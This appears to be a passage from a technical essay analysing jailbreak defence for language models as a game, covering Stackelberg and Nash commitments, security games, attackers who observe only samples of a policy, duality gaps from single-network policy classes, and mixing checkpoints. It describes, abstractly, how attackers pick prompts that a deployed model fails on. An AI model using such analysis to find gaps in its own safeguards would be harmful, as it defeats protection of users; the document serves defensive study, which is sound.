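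The refusal is also part of a Nash equilibrium, because nobody makes the informal request and so the defender loses nothing by replying badly to it. Wen and colleagues use subgame perfection to guarantee safe replies, but it rules this equilibrium out because a refusal is not the best reply to an informal request. In the game of Paulus and colleagues, the attacker sends every prompt it could plausibly write with some probability, so a deliberately worse reply lowers the defender's payoff. Training towards either kind of equilibrium would therefore lead the defender away from the refusal it should commit to here.

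The defender can give a partial answer with probability $r$ instead of always refusing. An informal request is then worth $3r$ to the requester, so verification is at least as attractive as long as $r$ is no more than $\tfrac23$. This holds only if the requester gets a single attempt. With two attempts and an independent draw each time, the chance of getting an answer at $r=\tfrac23$ is $\tfrac89$, and an informal request is worth 2.67. The defender would have to lower $r$ to about 0.42, and further if the requester could try again. If it could recognise returning requesters, it could avoid this by making one draw per person and keeping to the result.

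OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber is a real programme with a similar structure. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that it began in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and that OpenAI later added tiers for people who authenticate themselves as cybersecurity defenders. Individuals can verify their identity, and companies can request access for a team. OpenAI says it plans to tighten safeguards as models become more capable, and to provide pathways for legitimate defenders. How many people such a programme draws away from informal requests depends on how much the ordinary model refuses and how much trouble verification is.

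The argument for refusing fails if the requester has no acceptable alternative. A student may have no employer to vouch for them, or the checks may cost more than the verified service is worth. Others may prefer another company's model. If a fraction $f$ of requesters would not go through verification under any policy, and the defender loses 5 for each of them it refuses, always refusing loses $5f$ on average. Always giving a partial answer loses 4, because then everyone asks informally. Refusing is therefore better only if $f$ is below 0.8.

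None of this can happen if the payoffs are exactly opposed, as in Han and Zhu's game. Their defender can limit the damage by planning ahead, but cannot offer the attacker an outcome that is better for both of them.

### When the committed strategy is also a Nash strategy

A defender that doesn't know whether the attacker has studied its policy wants a strategy that is right in both cases. In zero-sum games, the minimax strategy is right in both. Korzhyk and colleagues show that a large class of general-sum games also has strategies that are both Stackelberg and Nash.

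In a security game, the defender assigns limited resources to targets and the attacker picks one target. Both payoffs depend only on which target the attacker hits and whether the defender is guarding it. Guarding a target must reduce both the defender's loss from an attack there and the attacker's payoff. The three-target game is an example, and its Stackelberg strategy of guarding all targets equally is also its Nash strategy.

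The result also requires a condition that Korzhyk and colleagues call SSAS ("subsets of schedules are schedules"). If a resource can guard a group of targets at once, it must also be able to guard any subset of that group.

In these games, the Nash strategies are the ones that minimise the attacker's payoff, and every Stackelberg strategy is one of them. Suppose instead that a Stackelberg strategy left the attacker with more than this minimum. The defender could switch to an attacker-minimising strategy, then reduce the guard on the targets that the attacker had found most attractive until they were again slightly more attractive than the rest. The attacker would still choose one of these targets, but its payoff would be lower than under the original strategy because the defender would be guarding each of them more heavily. The defender would therefore lose less, so the original strategy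 could not have been the best commitment.

Reducing the guard on some targets and leaving the rest alone is possible only if the subset condition holds. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example where it doesn't. The defender has one resource, which can guard targets 1 and 2 together or targets 3 and 4 together. Restated in losses, by subtracting the defender's payoffs from 10, the game is:

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 or 4 |
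|---|---|---|---|
| **Defender's loss if guarded** | 0 | 12 | 9 |
| **Defender's loss if unguarded** | 1 | 13 | 10 |
| **Attacker's payoff if guarded** | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| **Attacker's payoff if unguarded** | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The attacker never wants target 3 or 4, so without commitment the defender always guards targets 1 and 2. The attacker then gets more from target 2, so it attacks there and the defender loses 12. A Stackelberg defender guards targets 1 and 2 only half the time. Those two targets are then equally attractive, the attacker chooses target 1, and the defender loses 0.5. The defender guards targets 3 and 4 the other half of the time, though nobody attacks them, because it can't leave target 1 less protected without doing the same to target 2.

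If the resource could guard target 2 alone, the defender would guard target 2 all the time and target 1 two-thirds of the time. The attacker would again be indifferent and choose target 1, so the defender would lose one third. This defense is also a Nash strategy, as the theorem requires, but in the corresponding Nash equilibrium the attacker hits target 2 and the defender still loses 12.

Korzhyk and colleagues also tested random games with ten targets, 1,000 for each combination of settings. When the attacker could hit only one target but the subset condition failed, generally fewer than 6 per cent of games had a Stackelberg strategy that was not also a Nash strategy. That share fell to zero as the number of available schedules grew. The strategies differed much more often when the attacker could hit two or three targets at once, even in games that satisfied the subset condition.

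One of their examples shows why several attacks make such a difference. The defender can guard one of three targets, and the attacker hits two. If target 1 is attacked, the defender loses 11 when it is unguarded and 10 when it is guarded, while the attacker gains 3 or 1 respectively. If either of the other targets is attacked, the defender loses 3 when it is unguarded and 0 when it is guarded, while the attacker gains 2 or 0. In equilibrium, the defender leaves target 1 unguarded, because guarding it would reduce its loss by only 1, and loses 12.5 in total. A Stackelberg defender guards target 1 two-thirds of the time, which is just enough to send both attacks to the other targets, and loses 5.

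### Do language models meet the conditions?

If each target is a type of harmful request, the assumption of a single attack is doubtful, because a jailbreaker can pursue many types with the same account and many jailbreakers can work at once. The assumption may still fit someone who wants one specific answer and stops after getting it.

Whether the subset condition holds depends on how the defender protects the model. An operator whose filter blocks ten kinds of request can usually let one through by adding an exception, provided the filter can recognise that kind. A policy that can set each answer separately also satisfies the condition. Refusal training may not satisfy it, because the developer may be unable to undo its effect on one kind of request without changing the answers to others.

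Security games also assume that protecting a target always helps the defender when that target is attacked. The verified-access game violates this assumption because refusing an informal request increases the defender's loss from that request. Refusal is useful only because the requester goes elsewhere. Finally, security games assume that the payoff from attacking one target does not depend on how well the defender guards the others. This assumption fails when two harmless answers become dangerous in combination.

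In *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) propose applying security games to a different set of decisions: which items of human feedback to audit for deliberate corruption, which areas of a model's work to assign reviewers to before release, and which models to use for which tasks. In the second case, the targets are areas such as coding, medicine and law, and an attack is either a real attacker's choice of a lightly reviewed area or a failure that the developer didn't foresee.

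These problems fit the conditions better than the choice of a response policy does. A reviewer who can check both medicine and law can also be assigned just one of them, so the subset condition holds, and more review of an area should make failures there less likely to go unnoticed. But Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the payoffs are hard to estimate and can change quickly, that the range of tasks is open-ended, and that it is unclear how to represent a weakness spanning several tasks as a single target. Where the "attacker" stands for unforeseen failures, it has no aims for the defender to exploit. Planning for the worst failure then makes the problem zero-sum, so the Stackelberg defender is again a minimax defender.

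### An attacker who sees only a sample

Korzhyk and colleagues consider an attacker who, with some probability, sees the defender's exact mixture and otherwise sees nothing. They prove that a strategy which is both Stackelberg and Nash is still an equilibrium strategy for the defender in this larger game, whatever the probability. Screening half the time is such a strategy. At equilibrium, the defender loses 0.5 if the attacker has seen the mixture and 1.43 if not.

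An attacker with partial information can be much worse for the defender than either of these. Muthukumar and Sahai (2019), in *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, study a follower who sees a limited number of independent draws from the leader's mixture and treats the observed frequencies as the true ones. Suppose the attacker in the screening game has watched 25 conversations. If the defender screens each with probability one half, the attacker has an even chance of seeing screening in fewer than half of them, in which case it attacks. The defender loses 0.5 when the attacker stays away and 7 when it attacks, for an average of 3.75. This average is the same for any odd number of observations, however large, because the chance of seeing screening in fewer than half of them is always one half.

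Muthukumar and Sahai prove a general result for games in which the leader has two pure strategies, its best commitment is mixed, and its payoff jumps at that commitment. In these games, the leader's expected payoff from that commitment stays below the Stackelberg value by an amount that doesn't shrink to zero as the number of observations grows.

The remedy is to move the commitment slightly away from the tie, so that a small error in the attacker's estimate doesn't change its decision. Here is how three policies perform in the screening game:

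| Probability of screening | Loss if the attacker knows the probability | Loss if the attacker sees 25 draws |
|---|---|---|
| **1/2** | 0.5 | 3.75 |
| **3/4** | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| **1** | 1 | 1 |

A defender that screens three-quarters of the time loses slightly more than under the ideal commitment but almost always deters the attacker. If the attacker had only five observations, the defender would have to screen about 90 per cent of the time and would lose 0.93, almost as much as if it always screened. The minimax policy avoids this problem because it is pure, so the attacker sees the same action in every draw.

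Muthukumar and Sahai show that such adjusted commitments approach the Stackelberg value as the number of observations grows, provided the follower has more observations than the game has dimensions (roughly, the number of probabilities it has to estimate). They also prove that no commitment can beat the Stackelberg value by much when the follower has many observations, so the adjusted ones are nearly optimal. In random security games with five targets, the unadjusted Stackelberg commitment did badly on average, and the adjusted ones did much better even with very many observations.

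Zero-sum games don't have this weakness. The defender has already planned for the most damaging response, so an attacker who misreads the mixture can't do more damage than that. In a zero-sum game that Muthukumar and Sahai construct with three possible responses, an attacker who sees only one draw from the mixture chooses so poorly that the defender's loss, restated as 1 minus its payoff, falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

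Kim and colleagues defend the Stackelberg assumption as cautious. They concede that no outsider sees an entire auditing policy, but argue that a policy robust to partial leakage is likely to be robust in milder settings too. Their argument is sound if the payoffs are opposed. But if a policy is meant to deter, designing it for an attacker with full information does not necessarily make it robust to partial leakage. The defender that screens half the time does best against an attacker who knows exactly how often it screens, and loses more than seven times as much to one who has to guess the rate from a sample.

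## Why one network's policies can make moving first costly

If the attacker again gains exactly what the defender loses, moving first doesn't put the defender at a disadvantage as long as it can mix its policies freely. But a developer usually releases a single trained network, and the set of policies that one network can produce may not include every mixture of those policies.

A network with weights $\theta$ produces a policy $\pi_\theta$, and the policy class $\Pi$ is the set of these policies over all possible weights. The defender picks one policy from $\Pi$, while the attacker can still randomise over prompts with a distribution $q$.

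### Moving first never helps

For any policy $\pi$ in $\Pi$ and any attack distribution $q$,

$$\min_{\pi'\in\Pi}L(\pi',q)\ \le\ L(\pi,q)\ \le\ \max_{q'}L(\pi,q').$$

The left-hand side does not depend on $\pi$, and the right-hand side does not depend on $q$. The inequality therefore still holds if we choose $q$ to make the left side as large as possible and $\pi$ to make the right side as small as possible:

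$$\max_q\min_{\pi\in\Pi}L(\pi,q)\ \le\ \min_{\pi\in\Pi}\max_q L(\pi,q).$$

This result is called weak duality. *An Elementary Proof of a Minimax Theorem* (Calder, 2025) gives a similarly short proof. The proof assumes nothing about the loss or the shape of $\Pi$, so it holds for any network. The reverse inequality is harder to prove and sometimes false.

### Sion's theorem

Sion (1958), in *On General Minimax Theorems*, gave conditions under which the two sides are equal. In the terms of a jailbreak game, they are:

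1. The defender's and the attacker's sets of strategies are both convex, and at least one of them is compact (for probabilities over finitely many options, this means that the set contains its own boundary).
2. Against any fixed attack, the loss is quasi-convex and lower semicontinuous in the defender's strategy.
3. Against any fixed defence, the loss is quasi-concave and upper semicontinuous in the attacker's strategy.

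Quasi-convexity means that if two strategies each lose at most $c$, so does any mixture of them. Lower semicontinuity means that if a sequence of strategies each lose at most $c$, so does the strategy they converge to. The attacker's conditions are the same with "at most" replaced by "at least". Sion's proof relies on a theorem from topology. Komiya (1988) later gave a simpler proof in *Elementary Proof for Sion's Minimax Theorem*.

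Sion shows that the theorem fails without its continuity conditions. In his example, each player picks a number between 0 and 1. The defender loses 0 if it picks 0 and the attacker picks a number below one half, or if it picks 1 and the attacker picks one half or more. Otherwise it loses 1. The defender always loses 0 if it moves second and 1 if it moves first. Only upper semicontinuity fails, because when the defender picks 1, every attack below one half succeeds but the attack at exactly one half does not.

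A jailbreak game with finitely many prompts and responses meets almost all of these conditions. The expected loss is linear in the policy's probabilities and linear in the attacker's, so conditions 2 and 3 hold. The attacker's distributions form a compact convex set. Only one of the two sets has to be compact, so it doesn't matter that a network may approach some policies without reaching them. The only condition left to check is the convexity of $\Pi$.

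### Nonconvex in the weights, convex in the policies

When the loss is nonconvex in the weights, the usual theorem no longer applies, but the two values can still be equal. Papers on machine learning often attribute the gap between them to the nonconvex loss. For example, Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2020), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, write that the two values generally differ "due to the nonconvex-nonconcave nature of the problems".

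Suppose that in the two-filter game a single weight $\theta$ sets the probability of running filter A to $\sin^2\theta$. The losses are then

$$\text{family 1: } 0.5-0.4\sin^2\theta,\qquad \text{family 2: } 0.2+0.5\sin^2\theta.$$

Networks with $\theta=0°$ and $\theta=180°$ both always run filter B and lose 0.2 to family 2. Averaging their weights gives $\theta=90°$, which always runs filter A and loses 0.7, so the loss is not even quasi-convex in $\theta$. But the network runs filter A with probability $\sin^2\theta$, which takes every value from 0 to 1, so it can produce every mixture of the two filters. The game therefore still has the value $\tfrac{11}{30}$ in both orders of play, and the defender reaches it at $\theta\approx35.3°$.

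The same reasoning applies to any network, because

$$\min_\theta\max_q L(\pi_\theta,q)=\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\max_q L(\pi,q),$$

and likewise with the order reversed. The weights are only labels for the policies. Two networks with the same policy class have the same two values, even if one is much harder to train.

*Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent* (2021) calls games of this kind hidden convex-concave games, and calls weights that solve the hidden game, like 35.3° here, von Neumann solutions. *Regularized Gradient Descent Ascent for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) uses the same correspondence in a proof that starts by finding an optimal policy, then shows that any weights producing it are optimal too.

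The two values can be equal even when the loss is nonconvex in the policy itself. In a stochastic game, the players act over many rounds, and their actions affect the situation they face next. The expected loss involves products of probabilities from different rounds, so it need not be convex in either player's policy. Yet Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that zero-sum stochastic games of this kind have a Nash equilibrium, as *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes.

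### The quarter-circle game

Moving first can be a disadvantage when the policy class doesn't contain the average of two of its policies. In *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games*, Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues (2021) study games whose payoffs are nonconvex in the network weights but have the shape that Sion's minimax theorem requires in the functions or distributions the networks represent. They point out that the theorem still doesn't apply directly, because there may be no weights that produce the average of two networks.

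For example, suppose two prompts disguise harmful requests in different ways. The developer's network is too small to recognise both disguises reliably, and the developer has ruled out refusing everything. Let $a$ and $b$ be the probabilities that the network fails on prompts 1 and 2, and suppose that the achievable pairs are exactly those on the quarter circle

$$a^2+b^2=1,\qquad a,b\ge0.$$

A single weight $\theta$ between 0° and 90° describes the whole class, with $a=\cos\theta$ and $b=\sin\theta$. At 0° the network always fails on prompt 1 and never on prompt 2, and at 90° it does the opposite. The average of these two policies would fail half the time on each prompt, but the network cannot produce that average because $0.5^2+0.5^2$ is 0.5 rather than 1.

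If the defender commits first, the attacker will use whichever prompt fails more often. Lowering one failure rate below $1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.707, pushes the other above it, so the defender does best to make them equal. It chooses $\theta=45°$ and loses $1/\sqrt2$.

If the attacker commits first and sends prompt 1 with probability $q$, the defender minimises

$$q\cos\theta+(1-q)\sin\theta.$$

This function is concave between 0° and 90°, so it is smallest at one of the ends, where it equals $q$ or $1-q$. The attacker maximizes the smaller of these by sending each prompt half the time, which guarantees 0.5. The duality gap is therefore about 0.207.

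The game has no Nash equilibrium in which the defender uses a single network. The defender's best response to any attacker distribution is at an end of the curve. If the defender's network always fails on prompt 1, the attacker will send only prompt 1. The defender's best response is then the other end, where the network always fails on prompt 2, so the attacker switches to prompt 2. If the players keep taking turns to best-respond, the defender moves between the two ends forever and never tries the 45° network. Calder proves that, in general, an equilibrium exists exactly when the two values are equal and both players have strategies that attain them.

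Nor can the players get arbitrarily close to an equilibrium. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, measure the distance from equilibrium by the Nash gap, which for a policy $\pi$ and attack distribution $q$ is

$$\max_{q'}L(\pi,q')-\min_{\pi'\in\Pi}L(\pi',q).$$

The Nash gap is the sum of what each player could gain by deviating alone. Its first term is at least the defender's best loss when it moves first, and its second is at most what the attacker can secure when it moves first, so the Nash gap is never smaller than the duality gap. In the quarter-circle game, the smallest Nash gap is 0.207, which occurs when the defender uses the 45° network and the attacker tosses a fair coin.

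Neither of the two safety theorems for trained defenders applies here. Liu and colleagues assume that the policies have converged to a Nash equilibrium, but this game has none. Wen and colleagues require the defender to respond optimally to each prompt separately, which would mean $a=0$ and $b=0$ at once.

### Nonconvex classes without a gap

A nonconvex policy class does not always produce a gap. Suppose the curve of achievable failure rates bends the other way:

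$$(1-a)^2+(1-b)^2=1,\qquad 0\le a,b\le1.$$

This curve has the same two ends and also leaves out their average, but its middle network fails only 29.3 per cent of the time on each prompt, which is better than the average of the ends. A defender that commits to this network loses 0.293. An attacker who commits to choosing between the two prompts with a fair coin secures the same 0.293, because no network on the curve has a lower average failure rate across the prompts.

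Hellmuth Kneser and Ky Fan proved a theorem that covers this case, which Sion derives in his paper. In place of a convex policy class, it requires one that is "convexlike". For any two policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ in the class and any $t$ between 0 and 1, the class must contain a policy $\pi$ such that

$$L(\pi,x)\le t\,L(\pi_1,x)+(1-t)\,L(\pi_2,x)\quad\text{for every prompt }x.$$

The defender needs only a policy that does at least as well as the average against every prompt. If this condition holds and the attacker can randomise over finitely many prompts, the order of play makes no difference.

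The condition also holds for a model that can choose each answer separately, since one policy is then best at every prompt. The same would be true of a network that could refuse everything without penalty. The quarter circle doesn't meet the condition because no point on it has both failure rates at or below 0.5.

### Which player pays for moving first

A standard example with a larger gap is the loss $\sin(x+y)$, where the defender chooses an angle $x$ and the attacker an angle $y$, instead of a response and a prompt. An attacker who moves second can make the loss 1 for any $x$ by choosing $y=90°-x$, while a defender who moves second can make it $-1$ for any $y$ by choosing $x=-90°-y$. The two values are therefore 1 and $-1$, the maximum and minimum of a sine.

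Jin and colleagues use this function to show that a game with a smooth loss may have no equilibrium in pure strategies. At an equilibrium, neither player could gain by a small change, so the sine must be at a peak or a trough. But the defender would move away from a peak, and the attacker from a trough.

The gap again comes from missing averages, which a standard identity makes visible:

$$\sin(x+y)=\sin x\cos y+\cos x\sin y.$$

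In effect, the defender picks the point $(\sin x,\cos x)$ on a circle, the attacker picks $(\cos y,\sin y)$, and the loss is linear in each point. Either player could guarantee a loss of 0 by picking the centre of the circle, which is the average of any two opposite points, but neither can pick it because it is not on the circle.

*Towards convergence to Nash equilibria in two-team zero-sum games* (2021) describes a game in which two teams of two players each show heads or tails. If both teams are unanimous, the defending team wins 1 when the teams match and loses 1 when they differ. If only one team is split, it loses 0.5 to the other. The paper attributes the gap in this game to the nonconvexity of the loss function, but more exactly, the gap arises because teammates toss their coins separately. The defenders' best commitment is for each to toss a fair coin, which leaves them split half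 the time and loses them 0.25 on average. If they could share one coin, they would show two heads or two tails with equal probability and lose nothing on average. Separate coins cannot produce this strategy, even though it is the average of two strategies the defenders already have.

Calder has an example in which only the attacker lacks averages. The attacker chooses $-1$ or $1$, the defender chooses any number from $-1$ to $1$, and the loss is the product of the two. Together, the examples show which player pays for moving first:

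| Game | Who lacks averages | Loss if the attacker moves first | Loss if both had averages | Loss if the defender moves first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Calder's product game** | Attacker | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Quarter circle** | Defender | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.707 |
| **Two teams** | Both | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| **Sine** | Both | −1 | 0 | 1 |

When the loss is linear, being unable to average strategies can hurt a player who moves first but not one who moves second. The second mover already knows the opponent's choice, and against a known choice an average never does better than the best strategy in it.

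A real attacker can switch between prompts at will and so has every average available. The whole cost of the gap therefore falls on a defender that has to publish one network. (A defender that could toss a coin between the two end networks for each prompt would get back to 0.5.)

The attackers in training systems are more constrained because they, like the defenders, are networks. Liu and colleagues use a single set of weights for both the attacker and the defender, so changing one generally changes the other. But a Nash equilibrium is defined for players who can each change strategy alone.

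### Stackelberg, Nash and training on fixed attacks

The Stackelberg and minimax defenders still agree, because their agreement doesn't depend on convexity. Both choose the 45° network, but this is no longer a Nash strategy.

Ma, Yao and colleagues (2023) note in *Calm local optimality for nonconvex-nonconcave minimax problems* that most minimax problems in machine learning call for a Stackelberg solution rather than a Nash equilibrium. Jin and colleagues give the example of adversarial training, where one player picks a classifier and the other then picks noise to fool it.

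A developer who trains on a fixed collection of attacks solves yet another problem. Suppose 60 per cent of the attacks are prompt 1 and 40 per cent are prompt 2. The best network for this collection never fails on prompt 1 and always fails on prompt 2.

| How the defender chooses | Network chosen | Loss it expects | Loss once the attacker sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stackelberg or minimax** | 45° | 0.707 | 0.707 |
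| **Best for a 60:40 collection** | Never fails on prompt 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| **Best for a 50:50 collection** | Either end | 0.5 | 1 |
| **Nash** | None exists | – | – |

Paulus and colleagues warn that training on a fixed dataset leaves a model open to jailbreaks outside it. In the quarter-circle game, the dataset contains every possible attack, yet the trained network still fails completely on one. Changing the proportions doesn't help, because the 45° network is not the best response to any mixture of the two prompts. On a 50:50 dataset, it has the highest average loss of any network on the curve. The problem is less severe in the two-filter game, where the minimax mixture is at least one of the best responses to an attacker who uses the families in the proportions 5 to 4.

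To find the 45° network, the developer has to minimise the larger of the two failure rates, not a fixed average of them. Ma and colleagues describe a problem of the same form in fair classification, where the aim is to minimise a network's loss on its worst category. They rewrite it as a game against an opponent who chooses how much weight to give each category. The game has the same best worst-case loss as the original problem, but the weights have to respond to the network. If the developer fixes the weights first, the network may sacrifice one category.

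Even without a Nash equilibrium, there is usually a best policy to commit to. Jin and colleagues prove that a Stackelberg solution exists whenever the loss is continuous and both players choose from compact sets. With finitely many prompts, the worst-case loss is the maximum of finitely many continuous functions, so it is continuous, and a continuous function on a compact set attains its minimum.

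Compactness can fail if the weights are unbounded. For example, a failure rate of $1/(1+e^{\theta})$ falls as $\theta$ grows but never reaches zero, so no weight is best. But computers store each weight in a fixed number of bits, so a real network can produce only finitely many policies. At least one of them has the smallest worst-case loss, though gradient training may not find it.

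## How randomising over models restores the equality

A developer limited to one network from the quarter circle loses 0.707, but the developer can use several. Training produces checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights from different moments or runs. Suppose the developer keeps the two networks at the ends of the curve. One never fails on prompt 1 but always fails on prompt 2, and the other does the reverse. The server tosses a fair coin for each incoming prompt to decide which network answers. Each prompt then has an even chance of reaching the network that always fails on it, so the loss is 0.5 whichever prompt the attacker sends. An attacker who moved first could also secure 0.5, so the gap of 0.207 has closed.

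The same remedy works for any policy class. A real network can produce only finitely many policies, so a defender that may draw one of them at random is playing a finite game with mixed strategies, and the minimax theorem applies. Linear programming theory shows that the best mixture never needs more policies than there are prompts, so two checkpoints are enough here. This mixture gives no probability to the 45° network, which is the best one to release alone, and uses two networks that would each lose 1 if released alone.

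A language model already draws its answers at random, but that randomness is part of each policy on the curve. Flipping a coin to choose between two checkpoints adds the averages of those policies. This works only if the attacker doesn't know which checkpoint was chosen. If the two write in recognisably different styles, the attacker can identify the checkpoint from its first reply and target it with the next prompt.

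Some proposed defences send each query to a model picked at random from several. According to the survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), this reduces both successful attacks and refusals but requires more computing.

The developer can build a good mixture one network at a time. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023) does this with a method called double oracle. Each side keeps a list of models, solves the small game between the two lists, trains a new model to do well against the other side's current mixture, and adds it to its list. In the quarter-circle game, suppose the lists start with the 45° network and prompt 1. The defender first adds the network that never fails on prompt 1. The attacker then adds prompt 2, and the defender adds the network that never fails on prompt 2. The solution to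 the small game is now an even mixture of the networks at the two ends of the curve. The process stops there because no network on the curve does better against an attacker who is equally likely to use either prompt.

### Two classifiers that fail in different places

Much of the theory of randomising over networks comes from work on classifiers, programs that assign a label to an input such as a photograph. The attacker alters each input, within a fixed distance, to make the classifier choose the wrong label. The adversarial risk is the probability of an error when the attacker picks the worst alteration of every input. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) shows that if the attacker's objective includes a penalty for its alterations, then for any deterministic classifier, some randomised one performs better. In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial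 Examples Game*, Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) let the attacker randomise as well.

In their example, the inputs are points on a line. Half of the data is at 0 with a negative label, and a quarter is at each of $-1$ and 1 with a positive label. The attacker can move each point by at most 1. Classifier 1 labels a point positive if it is below $-\tfrac12$, and classifier 2 labels it positive if it is above $\tfrac12$. The table gives the positions within the attacker's reach that produce an error.

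| Original point | Share of data | Classifier 1 errs at | Classifier 2 errs at | Worst case for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0, negative** | 1/2 | −1 | 1 | Errs half the time |
| **−1, positive** | 1/4 | 0 | −1 and 0 | Always errs, at 0 |
| **1, positive** | 1/4 | 0 and 1 | 0 | Always errs, at 0 |

The attacker can make either classifier wrong on every point, so each has an adversarial risk of 1. Against an even mixture of the two, the attacker can still fool both classifiers on all the positive points by moving them to 0. But moving a negative point in either direction fools only one classifier, so the attack on that point succeeds with probability $\tfrac12$. The risk is therefore $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac34$.

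If the attacker always moved the negative points to 1, a defender who knew this would use classifier 1 and lower the risk to $\tfrac12$. The attacker can prevent this by choosing $-1$ or 1 with equal probability. Both classifiers then have a risk of $\tfrac34$, and neither player can gain by changing strategy.

Meunier and colleagues prove that such games have no duality gap when the defender can randomise over classifiers and the attacker over alterations. The loss must be bounded, and upper semicontinuous in the input so that a worst alteration exists. It need not be convex in the weights, so the theorem covers ordinary neural networks. The proof works because the expected loss is linear in the defender's probabilities, and because the distributions of altered data that the attacker can create form a convex, compact set. The defender may have no optimal mixture and only be able to approach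 the lowest worst-case loss, but an optimal mixture exists if the set of possible weights is compact and the loss is lower semicontinuous in the weights.

Their experiments give the theory modest support. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, mixtures of networks were a little over one percentage point more robust than a single adversarially trained network. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four. They caution that the amount of computation the experiments require makes it hard to draw precise conclusions.

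Their guarantees cover choosing the best weights for a fixed list of networks, but their method for training the networks is a heuristic. In *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) update the networks and their weights together. They prove that an idealised, continuous-time version of their algorithm converges to a mixed equilibrium.

### What a mixture needs, and what can replace it

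A mixture helps only if different attacks fool its members. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, turn this into an exact formula. For each input, take the probability that the network drawn is one the attacker could fool with some alteration, and subtract the largest probability of fooling it with any single alteration. They call the difference the matching penny gap, after the game in which one player tries to match the other's coin. Then

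$$\text{risk of the mixture}=\text{average risk of its members}-\text{average matching penny gap}.$$

In Meunier and colleagues' example, the gap is $\tfrac12$ at the negative points, which are half of the data, and zero elsewhere, so the formula gives $1-\tfrac14=\tfrac34$, as before.

This is a serious limitation for mixtures of checkpoints. Two checkpoints from the same training run probably have much the same weaknesses. A jailbreak that works on both gives the attacker the same payoff against the mixture as against either one. Meunier and colleagues note that attacks on image classifiers transfer easily between models, which is why they train each network against attacks on the whole mixture.

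The defender may also be able to do without randomising. In the same example, a classifier that labels everything negative errs only on the positive half of the data, and no attack can make it do worse. Its risk is $\tfrac12$, lower than the mixture's $\tfrac34$. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that with two labels, for any randomised classifier, some deterministic classifier does at least as well.

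Applying a suitable cutoff to a randomised classifier gives a deterministic one with no higher risk. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the randomised classifier labels $x$ positive, and consider the deterministic classifiers that label $x$ positive when $p(x)$ exceeds some cutoff between 0 and 1. Suppose the attacker can push $p$ down to 0.3 for some positive input. The randomised classifier then errs with probability 0.7, and the cutoffs from 0.3 to 1, which are 70 per cent of them, also produce an error. Negative inputs work the same way. The risk of the randomised classifier is therefore the average risk over all cutoffs, and at least one cutoff must do as well as the average. In the earlier example, cutoffs below $\tfrac12$ have a risk of 1 and the rest have a risk of $\tfrac12$, which averages to $\tfrac34$.

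Such a classifier usually lies outside the original class, because computing $p(x)$ means running every network in the mixture. A developer could do something similar with the two end networks of the quarter circle by running both on every prompt and refusing if either refuses. If each network refuses the harmful prompt it does not fail on, this rule blocks both prompts and the loss falls to 0. But it doubles the computing per prompt and refuses every harmless request that either network would refuse. Choosing between the networks by coin flip means running only one per prompt, and it refuses harmless requests at the average of their two rates.

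### From images to prompts

Meunier's theorem carries over to a single exchange with a language model. Its continuity conditions hold automatically when there are finitely many prompts. The rules can list the permitted rewrites of each request, such as those that keep its meaning, instead of setting a distance. The loss can depend on the original request as well as the reply, just as a classifier's loss depends on the true label. However, someone has to decide which rewrites to permit, because rewriting a request may change what the user is asking for, while a slightly altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat. The theorem also assumes opposed payoffs, so it does not show that the Stackelberg and minimax defenders coincide when the effort of an attack reduces the attacker's payoff.

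The result about cutoffs carries over less well, because it assumes that the attacker cannot change how common each label is. In the painkiller example, where a carer and a poisoner write the same text, the defender should randomise if the attacker decides which of them appears. If instead a fixed share of senders are harmful, either always answering or always refusing is best.

A language model also has more than two possible replies. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) constructs cases with more than two labels in which a randomised classifier can achieve significantly lower risk than any deterministic one. A filter that only blocks or allows is closer to the two-label case than a model that can also give a partial answer or a safe alternative.

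### One larger network in place of a mixture

Running several networks is inconvenient, and developers usually release only one. Gidel and colleagues ask when a single network can replace a mixture of networks. Their limited-capacity minimax theorem has three steps.

One approach allows each player to use any average of the networks in its class. These averages form the convex hull of the class, the smallest convex set that contains it. If both classes are compact, Sion's theorem applies to their hulls, so the game has a value.

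The second step replaces the optimal average, which may involve a great many networks, with a smaller one. Draw $K$ networks at random from the optimal mixture and give each the same weight. If $K$ is large enough, their average loss is close to that of the full mixture against every attack at once. For $N$ prompts and a loss between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far averages stray, shows that some set of $K$ networks comes within $\varepsilon$ of the value if

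$$K>\frac{\ln N}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $10^{500}$ prompts and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the formula gives about 58,000 networks. That is small compared with the number of prompts, but far too many to train. The true requirement may be much lower, since the same formula gives 35 networks for the quarter-circle game, where two are enough. Gidel and colleagues' bound applies when the opponent is also a network, and it grows with the number of weights in the opponent's network.

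The third step builds one larger network that imitates the small mixture. If the game depends on the average of the networks' outputs, the larger network can contain all $K$ networks side by side and average their outputs in its last layer. If the game depends on a random draw among the networks, the larger network takes a random number between 0 and 1 as input, and this number determines which of the $K$ networks it imitates. In both cases, the larger network's size grows roughly in proportion to $K$.

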